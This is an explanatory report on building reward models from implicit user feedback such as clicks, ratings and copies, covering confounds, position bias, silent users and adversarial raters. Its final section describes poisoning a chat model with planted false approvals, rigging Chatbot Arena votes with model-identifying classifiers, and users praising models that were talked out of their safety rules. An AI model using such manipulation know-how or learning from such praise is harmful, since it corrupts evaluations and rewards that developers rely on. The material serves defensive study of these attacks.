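The main drawback is that few listings get enough visitors for this test. The shop needs about 11,000 views of each translation of product A to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 1.5% and 2.0% at the usual 5% significance level. Product B needs nearly 20,000 views of each translation, because clicks vary more when the click rate is higher.

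Pooling data across products helps show which translation system is better. A thousand products with eleven views of each translation give roughly as much information about this as one product with 11,000 views of each, but they reveal very little about which translation of any particular title is better. For training, the developer can fit a reward model to the pooled comparisons so that it learns patterns, such as whether shoppers prefer "candado" to "cerradura" in titles for locks. Comparing clicks within each product removes the product effect before training.

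Showing two translations to different groups of shoppers also means that some shoppers get the worse one. The translations have to differ in ways a shopper would notice, and the search results must be in the same order for both groups, since position affects clicks too.

Shoppers also choose among the listings on a page, so a clearer title may take its extra clicks from the other listings. A test that randomises each title separately would count those clicks as a gain, even if the shop's total clicks did not rise. To measure the effect on the whole shop, the developer should assign each *visitor* to one translation system and use it for every title that visitor sees.

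For chat assistants, the user's request confounds ratings the way the product does for translations. Some requests attract more hearts than others whatever the answer, and long requests rarely recur word for word, so a log is unlikely to contain two answers to the same long request. Randomly assigning each request to one of two models works without repeats, because in the long run both models get a similar mix of requests and users.

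### Cheaper remedies

Sometimes a log already contains two translations of the same title because the shop updated its translation system while the listing was up. Comparing clicks before and after the update holds the product fixed and requires no new data, but it doesn't hold the date fixed. Christmas may have come in between, the seller may have cut the price or uploaded a better photograph, and raters' standards may have drifted. The comparison also excludes listings that were up for only a few days. A control group of listings whose translations did not change corrects for seasonal effects, but not for changes sellers made to their own listings.

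Hiding the photograph removes one confound but leaves the price, the product and the seller in place. Few shops would want to hide photographs from real customers. It is more practical to show only the two titles to a panel of bilingual raters, much as Di and colleagues showed their workers only the photographs. But shoppers never see titles on their own. The German speakers in Calixto and colleagues' study found listings harder to follow without photographs, so a panel may mark down vague wording that would not trouble shoppers.

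A shop can also ask separate questions about the translation, the product and the seller, so that a customer with a late parcel can complain about the seller instead of marking down the translation. *The Value of Multi-Dimensional Rating Systems* combines a natural experiment with two randomised ones and finds that separate ratings are more informative than a single overall rating and help consumers find products that suit them. This is encouraging, but those ratings covered different aspects of a product, so the finding doesn't show whether an annoyed customer can judge a translation fairly. A longer form may also put people off rating at all.

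The last option is statistical adjustment. The developer trains a model to predict clicks or stars from the price, category, seller and photograph, without the translation, and uses the remainder as the reward:

adjusted reward = actual signal − signal predicted from the listing

The features have to be in the log, and eBay's star log had none of them. Photographs are awkward to record as a feature, but Calixto and colleagues show one way to do it. They ran each product photograph through an existing image-recognition network and gave the resulting numbers to their translation system as input. An adjustment model could use the same numbers.

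Adjustment has three weaknesses:

- It cannot correct for what nobody recorded. Di and colleagues split their clicks by price and by type of seller, and still thought it necessary to run a survey in case something else explained the preference.
- It needs good and poor translations of comparable products. In the log with only A-good and B-poor, the attractive photograph always comes with the poor translation, so no model can tell which of them earned the clicks.
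- It can remove part of the effect the developer is looking for. A good translation increases sales, so adjusting for a listing's past sales would subtract some of the credit that the translation deserves.

I would use adjustment mainly to reduce noise in a randomised test, where omitting a feature makes the estimate somewhat less precise but does not bias it.

### What better translation did to eBay's sales

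Economists have isolated the effect of better translation on eBay exports without running an experiment. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system, starting with trade between the United States and Latin America. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, the share of Spanish titles that expert judges accepted rose from 82% to 90%. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) estimates that the new system increased exports on the platform by 10.9%.

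Sales to Latin America might have grown that year anyway, because of a marketing campaign or a stronger economy. Comparing them with sales to other countries is risky too, since eBay may have introduced the system where it expected trade to grow. The researchers therefore compared listings *within* the same countries. A long title takes more effort to read in a foreign language than a short one, so a better translation should do more for listings with long titles. In simplified form, their model is

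growth in exports after the change = growth common to all listings + β × number of words in the title

A campaign that raises exports equally across all listings affects the first term but not β. The estimate of β was 1.06% per word, so exports of products with fifteen-word titles grew about 10.6% more than exports of products with five-word titles. The overall figure of 10.9% corresponds to a title of a little over ten words.

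The design fails if something else that favoured products with long titles, such as a promotion for electronics, happened at the same time. The paper's online appendix has several checks on this. The effect remained after adding controls for product and market characteristics. Two other launches of the system, at different times in 2014, gave estimates in the same direction, 0.8% per word for British and Irish exports to France, Italy and Spain, and 0.5% for exports to Russia. The Russian figure is less trustworthy because sanctions over Crimea began in the same period. The effect was generally larger for cheap products and for inexperienced buyers. This would make sense if the obstacle was the effort of reading the listing, because buyers have little reason to make that effort to save a few dollars.

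The appendix also compares countries directly, and estimates the increase for Spanish-speaking Latin America at 17.5%. That comparison starts in May 2014, when eBay began using the new system to translate search queries, so the estimate includes the benefit of better search as well as better titles. Clicks in the log also depend on both, since a shopper can click a well-translated title only if the search finds the product.

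The trade study is good evidence that shoppers respond to translation quality, so clicks and purchases contain some information about it. But other causes can easily obscure that information. Replacing the whole translation system raised exports by 10.9%, while showing a dress on a person was associated with a 16% difference in clicks. Clicks and exports are different outcomes, but a photograph seems able to affect a listing about as much as a new translation system.

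A more basic limitation for training is that the study's method estimates one number for thousands of listings together. That number can help a company decide whether a new system is worth having, but it doesn't provide a reward for any individual title.

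## Correct clicks for position and for missing feedback

To turn clicks into rewards for individual titles, a developer has to decide what a missing click means. A shopper who doesn't click may have disliked the title or never scrolled far enough to see it. A chat assistant user who copies nothing may have been happy with the answer and closed the window. Search researchers have worked on unseen results for two decades, but satisfied users who give no feedback are a newer and harder problem for reward models.

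### Position bias

*Position bias* is the advantage an item gets from a high rank because more people see it there. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 29 Cornell students while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results about equally often and at lower ones less often. Attention dropped again around the sixth or seventh result, where most students had to scroll.

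The students also clicked the top result far more often than the second, though they looked at both. Google might have put the better result on top. To check, the researchers recruited 22 more students. They secretly swapped the top two results for some and reversed the order of the whole page for others. Separate judges compared how relevant the results looked.

When students clicked only one of the top two results on the unaltered pages, they chose the top one 19 times out of 20 if the judges preferred it. If the judges preferred the second result, students chose it only 2 times out of 7. On the swapped pages, they chose the second result 7 times out of 17 when it was the better one. The samples are small, but they suggest that people click the top result partly because they trust the search engine, an effect called *trust bias*.

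Relevance still affected clicks. When the order of the results was reversed, the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

Joachims and colleagues therefore suggested treating clicks as comparisons. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the third probably looked better. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges matched one another 89.5% of the time. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) found that such comparisons were also reasonably accurate when the two results came from successive rewordings of a query.

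With this method, a click can only show that the user preferred a lower result to a higher one, so a system trained on these comparisons tends to reverse the existing ranking. The method also needs a record of what the user skipped, which eBay did not keep.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The *examination model* splits the probability of a click into two factors:

P(click) = P(seen at that rank) × P(appeal once seen)

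The chance that an item is seen depends only on its rank, and its appeal depends only on the item itself and the query. The appeal of a shopping listing includes its photograph and price, so correcting for position does not remove those confounds.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers load a page with title A at rank 1, where everybody sees it, and 1,000 load a page with title B at rank 4, where a quarter of them do:

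| | Title A, rank 1 | Title B, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 page loads | 40 | 20 |
| Raw click rate | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Probability of being seen | 1 | 0.25 |
| Corrected click rate | 0.04 / 1 = 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 |

A gets twice as many clicks, but B is twice as appealing to the people who see it. Only about 250 shoppers saw B, and 20 of them clicked.

*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the probability that the user saw the item, so each click on B counts as four. On average this recovers the item's appeal, because the click rate is the appeal multiplied by that same probability.

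Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) built a training method on this idea in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. For each click in the log, they divide the rank a new system would give the clicked result by the propensity at the rank where the user found it. They then train the system to minimize the sum of these values. Results without clicks add nothing to the sum, so there is no need to estimate whether the user saw them.

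The correction makes estimates noisier. The 95% confidence interval for A's corrected rate runs from 0.028 to 0.052, and B's from 0.045 to 0.115. The noise is worse further down the page, where a click on an item that 1% of shoppers see counts as a hundred clicks. A common remedy is *clipping*, which raises any propensity below a chosen threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, no click counts as more than ten. Clipping reduces the noise but underrates items at the bottom of the page.

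The answer also depends on accurate propensities. If half of the shoppers saw rank 4, rather than a quarter of them, B's corrected rate would be 0.04, the same as A's. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small propensities was tolerable but underestimating them could do harm, and even a rough correction could work better than none.

Trust bias is a more serious problem. People who trust the search engine click unsuitable results more often near the top. If they made these mistakes equally often at every rank, the mistakes wouldn't change which ranking comes out best. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that under trust bias no choice of weights can be relied on to rank systems correctly. A weight reduces the influence of deserved clicks along with mistaken ones, when only the mistaken ones should be removed.

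Their alternative subtracts before it divides:

appeal = (click rate − β) / α

β is the probability that a shopper clicks an unsuitable item at that rank, and α is how much that probability rises if the item is suitable. If shoppers click 1% of unsuitable items and all suitable ones at rank 1, A's appeal is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.99, about 0.03. The method worked in experiments with simulated clicks, but the developer has to estimate two numbers for every rank instead of one.

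### Estimating the propensities

The most direct way to estimate propensities is to move items between ranks. On a search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues spent a week swapping the top result with one at a randomly chosen rank down to 21, then compared how often users clicked the same kind of result at each rank. If users click top results on 4% of pages when they stay at rank 1 and on 1% when they move to rank 4, users see rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1. This method gives only the ratios between propensities, which are enough to put items in order.

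The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12. They then trained a ranking system on three weeks of ordinary clicks, weighted by these propensities. The system significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking with live users.

Swapping results makes some pages worse for users. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a way to avoid new swaps by using logs from several ranking systems, which companies often have from A/B tests. Different systems put the same result at different ranks, so their logs contain something like a swap. The method requires the systems to have received similar queries, which random assignment in an A/B test ensures.

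A third approach learns the position effect and the item's appeal together from the click log. In a *two-tower model*, one part scores the position, another scores the item's content, and the model converts the sum of the scores into a click probability. After training, the developer ranks items by the content score alone.

### Results on Baidu's search log

The Chinese search company Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion searches and expert ratings of the results for about 7,000 queries. Researchers can train a model on the clicks and check it against the expert ratings. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested several corrections this way, including inverse propensity weighting and two-tower models.

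Position bias was clearly present, and four methods of estimating it gave broadly similar results. Correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently bring their rankings closer to the experts' ratings.

The figures below are for *discounted cumulative gain*, which credits a ranking for each highly rated result in its top ten, with more credit for results nearer the top. A random order scores 6.69.

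| Model | Without correction | With inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on existing text features, learning from each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| The same, learning from all the results on a page together | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model trained from scratch, learning from each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| The same, learning from all the results on a page together | 8.48 | 7.45 |

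Weighting raised the score slightly in one row and lowered it in the others, by a lot for the language models. The two-tower correction did better than weighting when the language model learned from each result separately, raising its score from 7.25 to 7.46. That gain is small compared with the gain from learning from whole pages. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that matches query words to documents and uses no clicks, scored 9.54. It beat every model trained on clicks, including models that received the BM25 score as an input.

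Hager and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Users may want different things from a search than experts think they should. The experts also rated documents from the top thousand candidates, while the click log covers only the top ten. Only about 13% of the rated queries appear in the training data. If the experts' ratings are a poor guide to what users want, the corrections may have worked without improving the test results. We can't tell from this study whether that happened, and it covers only one search engine.

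Better click prediction is weak evidence of a better reward. Position explains many clicks, so a model that accounts for it will predict clicks better even if it learns nothing new about quality. The corrected reward should go through the same expert audit as the raw one.

Estimated propensities can also be wrong. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), an entry in a competition on the Baidu log, reports learned propensities that did not fall with rank. The team suspected that invalid clicks, attacks and differences in how results looked had distorted the estimates. It used the click rate at each rank instead, but that overstates position bias wherever the better results are already at the top.

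### When position and appeal cannot be separated

Two-tower models are popular in industry, but several studies found that they got worse as the logging system got better. This is a problem for companies, which are always trying to improve the system that produces their logs. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) distinguish two causes in *Unidentified and Confounded?*.

The log may not contain enough information to separate the effect of a listing's position from its appeal. Suppose every listing always appears at the same rank. The model could raise the position score for rank 4 by one point, lower the appeal score of every listing shown there by one point, and still predict the same clicks. Collecting more clicks would not help. Some listings have to appear at more than one rank, so that chains of shared listings connect all the ranks. Similar listings at different ranks can also connect them,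 provided the model gives similar scores to similar listings.

The other cause is a model that leaves something out, which does damage when the model's errors vary with position. Earlier researchers had blamed the decline on confounding, because a good logging system puts appealing items at the top and so position and appeal are correlated. Hager and colleagues prove that this confounding does no damage if the model can represent how users really click and the log contains enough overlap.

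For example, a shop might place trusted sellers at the top but include no information about sellers in its click model. Shoppers click those listings partly because they trust the sellers, but the model can attribute the extra clicks to rank. It then overestimates position bias and underestimates how much the titles at the top contributed to clicks.

The researchers simulated this by giving the logging system 136 features of each result and the two-tower model only 100 of them. The model misestimated position bias, and the error grew as the rankings became less random. The clicks were simulated on results from a Bing dataset, so the size of the problem in real logs is uncertain.

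Adding the missing features is the best remedy. Otherwise the developer can weight each record by the inverse of how often the log shows that item at that rank. In the simulations this removed the extra error from the logging system, but not the error the model would have made on randomly ordered results. It had no effect when the ranking never varied, so it is hard to do without some randomisation.

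eBay's search matched the English titles, so a good Spanish title could not raise its own listing's rank. Position would then be mostly noise in a comparison of translations. But a messy English title might both rank lower and translate badly, which would make position a confound.

### Silence from satisfied users

A chat assistant usually shows one answer at a time, so rank matters less. The main problem is missing feedback, because most satisfied users give none. Meta's reward model, for example, put every reply without a heart in the same class, whether the user had enjoyed it or hated it.

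A model that treats silence as dislike will underrate the kinds of answers that satisfied users rarely respond to. Suppose 80% of users like the answers to factual questions, and the same share like the replies in open conversation. If 40% of the satisfied users copy a factual answer and 2% copy a conversational one, the copy rates are 32% and 1.6%, so the model would score the factual answers twenty times higher. If satisfied users left signals equally often for every kind of answer, treating silence as dislike would lower all the scores by the same factor and leave their order intact.

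Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM for this problem. It treats a signal such as a copy as the product of two things that nobody observes directly:

signal = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user liked the answer. Action is 1 if the user is someone who would copy this answer if they liked it. A copy appears only when both are 1, which leaves four groups:

| Group | Liked the answer? | Would copy it if they liked it? | Copy in the log? |
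|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Everyone who copied belongs to the positive and active group. A user who didn't copy could be in any of the other three groups, so the method assigns a probability to each.

It does this with two estimators, small neural networks that share a pretrained language model. For each request and answer, one estimates the probability *r* that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates the probability *a* that the user would act. The preference estimator becomes the reward model. If the user was silent, the probability that they nevertheless liked the answer is

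*w* = *r*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ra*)

If an answer has *r* = 0.6 and almost everyone who likes such answers copies them (*a* = 0.9), a user's failure to copy it strongly suggests that they didn't like it, and *w* is 0.13. Silence tells us very little if hardly anyone copies answers they like (*a* = 0.1), so *w* is 0.57, close to *r*.

Training then uses *w* as a partial label. The preference estimator minimises the average of

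−[*w* log *r* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *r*)]

where *w* is 1 for an answer that the user copied. Treating silence as dislike would mean setting *w* to 0 for all the others. The action estimator minimises the same expression with *a* in place of *r*, and with the probability that the user would have acted in place of *w*. For a silent user, that probability is *a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *ra*). At each step the method computes these labels from the current estimates, holds them fixed while it adjusts both estimators, and then computes them again.

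Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on three public datasets in which every answer already has a rating. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
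| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

These are large improvements over treating silence as dislike, but older methods that account for satisfied users who stay silent achieve most of the gain. ImplicitRM adds 0.03 to 0.05 to the best of them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, compared with 0.84 when the reward model had treated silence as dislike.

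### Is the correction unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct, which requires the correct *r* and *a*, but the log shows only the product of the two.

Suppose users copy 8% of answers of a certain kind. Perhaps 80% of users like them and a tenth of those copy, or perhaps 20% like them and 40% of those copy:

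0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Both explanations predict the same log, however many users it covers, but the probability that a silent user liked the answer is 0.78 under one and 0.13 under the other. Swapping *r* and *a* also leaves the predicted copy rate unchanged, so nothing in the equations prevents the "preference" estimator from learning which answers are convenient to copy.

A two-tower model has the same weakness when listings never change rank. Swapping listings solves the problem there because it changes each listing's chance of being seen without changing its appeal. A chat company could similarly make the copy button more prominent for a random half of its users. If copying doubled, *a* must have doubled, but it could have gone from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8. To find the actual value of *a*, the company would have to ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

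It may not always need the level. When two answers respond to the same request, users who like either one may be about equally likely to copy it. The answer with more copies is then probably the better one, and there is no need to estimate *a*. This fails if the answers differ in format, because a block of code is easier to copy than the same advice in a paragraph.

The method also assumes that, for a given request and answer, whether a user likes the answer is unrelated to whether they are the sort of person who copies answers they like. That could easily be false. Suppose half the people who ask a coding question are professionals who copy any answer they like into their project, and 40% of them like this one. The other half are curious beginners who never copy answers, and 80% of them like it. Overall, 60% of users are satisfied, but the copy rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Even a developer who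 knew that half of users copy answers they like would calculate 0.2 / 0.5 and conclude that 40% were satisfied.

The experiments don't test these weaknesses very hard, because the implicit feedback was simulated. Wang and colleagues took the datasets' explicit ratings, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, not people, and split them at the median into liked and disliked. They then generated user signals with a probability that depended on the true label, and used random masking to set the share of liked answers that kept a signal. The simulation doesn't make factual answers easier to copy than conversation, although that difference was a main reason for developing the method.

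Real signals can also be much rarer than the simulated ones. In one experiment, the share of liked answers that received a signal ranged from 10% to 90%, and ImplicitRM's advantage was greatest at 10%. If users like half of the messages from Meta's assistant, about 0.2% of the liked messages get a heart. ImplicitRM might help most when signals are this rare, or it might have too few to learn from.

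Finally, ImplicitRM treats every signal as sincere. It always counts a copied answer as one the user liked, even if the user copied it by accident or to mislead the system.

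## Find careless and adversarial raters

Correcting clicks for position and silence does not help with users who rate without paying attention, or who want to change the system. Bad feedback has four main sources:

| Source | Example | Effect on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Careless users | A shopper taps five stars to close the rating box | Adds noise and makes good and bad outputs look more alike |
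| Sincere users with harmful aims | A user thanks a chat assistant for help it should have refused | Rewards bad behaviour with honest praise |
| Organised manipulators | Several sellers agree to mark down a rival's titles | Moves chosen outputs in a chosen direction |
| Automated accounts | A script votes for the same model thousands of times | Does the same on a larger scale |

Some automated accounts are not meant to do harm. For example, a web crawler that follows every link on a page leaves clicks in the log, but those clicks don't favour any title.

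### Why averaging is not enough

With enough ratings, careless users do little harm. Suppose one title deserves 4.5 stars and another deserves 2, and a fifth of users pick their stars at random, averaging 3. The expected averages are 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.2 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The gap shrinks from 2.5 stars to 2, but the better title still scores higher.

False ratings aimed at one title can change the ranking. If four honest ratings average 4.5 and two rivals each add a one-star rating, the average falls to (4 × 4.5 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 3.33. More ratings don't help if the false ones grow in proportion, since 400 honest ratings and 200 false ones also average 3.33. Coordinated errors don't cancel as independent errors tend to, because they all move the average in the same direction.

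At eBay, even independent errors had little chance to cancel, because the log had only about 2.1 ratings per title and 66% of titles had just one. A single person, honest or not, set the reward for about 46,000 titles. The remaining titles had about 4.3 ratings each, so two false ratings would have changed their rewards a lot too. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that some users gave false ratings on purpose, and the log contained no rater identities they could use to check.

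### Planted clicks on Bing

A dispute between Google and Microsoft shows how little it takes to influence a system that has no other evidence. In 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was learning from which Google search results people clicked. Microsoft could collect those clicks through Internet Explorer and an optional toolbar.

Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes how Google tested whether Bing was copying its results. Google invented about 100 queries that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each. About 20 of its engineers then searched for these queries at home, using Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar, and clicked the planted pages. Two weeks later, Bing began showing the planted pages for seven to nine of the queries.

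Microsoft denied copying. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, the company wrote that click data was one of more than a thousand inputs to its rankings, and called the test a form of "click fraud". An earlier reply, quoted in Time's *Search Engine Fight* (2011), described the results as "extreme outliers in tail query ranking", meaning they involved only very rare searches. Cutts replied for Google in *My thoughts on this week's debate* that rare queries were the easiest to test. He thought the experiment proved that clicks on Google influenced Bing's rankings, though only Microsoft could say how much.

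The two accounts are compatible. On a popular query, a thousand other inputs would probably outweigh 20 people's clicks. On a nonsense word like "hiybbprqag", there was nothing to outweigh them, yet the planting still failed more than nine times out of ten, for reasons Google didn't know. An eBay title with one rating is in much the same position, because there are no other ratings to outweigh it.

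### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Researchers have also used its published votes to train reward models, so votes that don't reflect users' real judgments can make the rewards less accurate.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 of these votes and replaced 10% with random ones, like those careless users might cast. Of the three models they tracked, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. When they simulated a developer using 10% of the votes to promote its own model, each of the three rose at least four places. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, which helps explain why random votes could move them so far.

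The site hides the models' names until after the vote to prevent this kind of favouritism, but models have recognisable habits of wording. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities trained simple classifiers that could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. They then simulated an attack on a leaderboard built from 1.7 million real votes. Moving a highly ranked model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, and raising the lowest model they considered by four places took 381, because it had fewer honest votes to outweigh.

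Casting those votes takes many requests, because the target model appears in only a small share of comparisons. The climb from fifth to first needed about 206,000. New models need fewer because the site shows them more often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the site tells companies when testing of their model begins, which may make manipulation easier.

When the leaderboard simulations came out, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings. The site already had some protection against bots, but Zhao and colleagues got past it in October 2024 with 100 automated requests. They voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the rankings.

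### False feedback to a chat assistant

Ordinary users of a chat assistant choose what to ask and which answers to approve, but they can't edit its training data or write its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can teach a model something false through prompts and approvals alone.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on 2,000 examples of feedback. In 10% of the examples, a simulated attacker approved a false statement, and the rest was ordinary feedback on other subjects from a public dataset. The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer. The models chose a false claim about an invented animal 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

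The model's general ability hardly changed. It scored about 60% on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63% before training. A developer who checked only such scores would not notice the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same amount of false feedback, it mostly gave its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were false, it repeated the claim about the animal only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was an exception, where the model wrote code with the planted weakness in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to make it contradict facts it has already learned.

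Having millions of honest users doesn't always protect a model from a few dishonest ones, though companies sometimes assume it does. In the financial news experiment, the number of false examples mattered more than their share. With 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. The ordinary feedback was about other things, so it did little to correct the headline. Honest ratings can outweigh false ones only if they are about the same output, or one similar enough for the model to learn from both.

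The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the simulated pipeline did not screen users or check their feedback. A commercial developer may do both. The result also depends on the training method. With a second common method, the reported effect was only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues still considered the weakness serious enough to contact the major providers.

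### Sincere praise for the wrong behaviour

Some feedback is bad for training even though the user means it. Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people use a free GPT service for everyday tasks.

Annotators labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.74 for sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither and 0.60 for the finer categories. Users often complained or corrected the model but rarely praised it. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained some feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards.

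For a larger analysis, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find user feedback in two collections of chats. They then compared requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and random requests. In both collections, requests that led to praise had slightly higher automatic toxicity scores. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model when it went along with an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and the praise encouraged it to continue.

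In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that earned praise were the best written and most demanding, so much of the praise may have been deserved. Complaints had little to do with refusals in either collection, since the models refused less than 3% of requests, and about as often before praise as before complaints.

The toxicity difference is small, and the explanation for it comes from reading examples, with no count of how often it applies. GPT-4o-mini also found only 36% of the messages with feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. I would trust any estimate of how many users praise harmful compliance less than the finding that some do.

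Liu and colleagues then tried training on the feedback. One method made praised answers more probable and criticised answers less so. Another had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. As a control, they did the same with random requests. These are the scores for one small model, Vicuna-7B, trained on LMSYS conversations:

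| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Reward praised answers, penalise criticised ones | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| New answers written after seeing the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 |

Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model, which needs no user feedback. The complaints helped somewhat on short questions but hurt on harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, so a model that has learned to guess users' unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

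Using praise directly as a reward didn't help Vicuna on one test and hurt it on the other. Mistral-7B did improve, by much more with WildChat feedback than with LMSYS feedback. Everyday users may give more useful praise than people testing a chatbot's limits, which could explain the difference, but the two collections also differ in many other ways.

Some users are honestly satisfied with answers that break the rules, so looking for dishonest raters will not solve this problem. The developer has to check the request and the answer, and withhold the reward if the answer breaks the rules, even if the user liked it.

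### Make false feedback expensive

The simplest defence against manipulators is to limit how much feedback each account can give. The leaderboard simulations come with a formula for what an attack costs:

cost = accounts needed × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of preparation

If the site sets no limits, an attacker needs only one account and each action is nearly free. Preparation, mainly training the classifier that recognises the target model, cost about $440. If the site allowed 100 requests per account and each account needed a $1 phone number, the 206,000 requests needed to move a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts and add $2,060.

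A stronger measure is to ignore votes on requests that somebody has used before. The attacker must then prepare a classifier for every new request, at an estimated $2.20 each, which brings the cost of the same attack to about $450,000. The measure fails if the attacker can recognise the model's answer to any request, for example from a hidden watermark.

Limits and logins mainly stop automated accounts. They don't stop careless raters, or 20 real people who each give one false rating. Requiring a login may also change who takes part and what they ask, since some people behave differently when they are not anonymous. A shop can avoid some of these problems by accepting ratings only from existing customers and only one per title, though a group of rival sellers could still meet both conditions.

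### Look for unusual raters

Chatbot Arena also compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. The test described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates how probable a user's votes would be if that user had typical preferences, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated typical users have votes as improbable. It catches an attacker who votes for one model whenever it appears and at random otherwise.

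A more careful attacker can vote according to the public ranking whenever the target model isn't involved, so that their votes look like everyone else's. The site could publish a slightly inaccurate ranking and look for users whose votes match its errors, but everyone else would then get an inaccurate ranking too. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also reports that the effect of manipulation was difficult to eliminate completely.

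Timing is another clue. If a product title normally gets two ratings a month and then gets six one-star ratings in an hour, somebody may have organised them. Checking for bursts catches hurried campaigns and simple scripts but misses people who spread their ratings over several weeks. It can also raise a false alarm, because a faulty update to the translation system would produce a burst of honest complaints.

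A different approach estimates how reliable each rater is. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works roughly like this:

1. Guess the true label of each output from the majority of its ratings.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each label to outputs of each true kind.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

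Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time call a translation bad, and one who is right 90% of the time calls it good. If good and bad translations are equally common and the raters err independently, the odds that it is good are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, although a majority vote would label it bad. The method can also use ratings from someone who is nearly always wrong, by reversing them.

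This works well against careless users and isolated liars. But if a coordinated group outnumbers the honest raters on the same outputs, the method will tend to treat the group as reliable and the honest raters as mistaken. It also requires several raters per output and a record of who gave each rating. For most titles, eBay's log had neither.

### Filter trolls with a model

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that compares each rater's labels with a model's predictions rather than with other raters' labels. It therefore works with one rating per item, as long as the log identifies the users.

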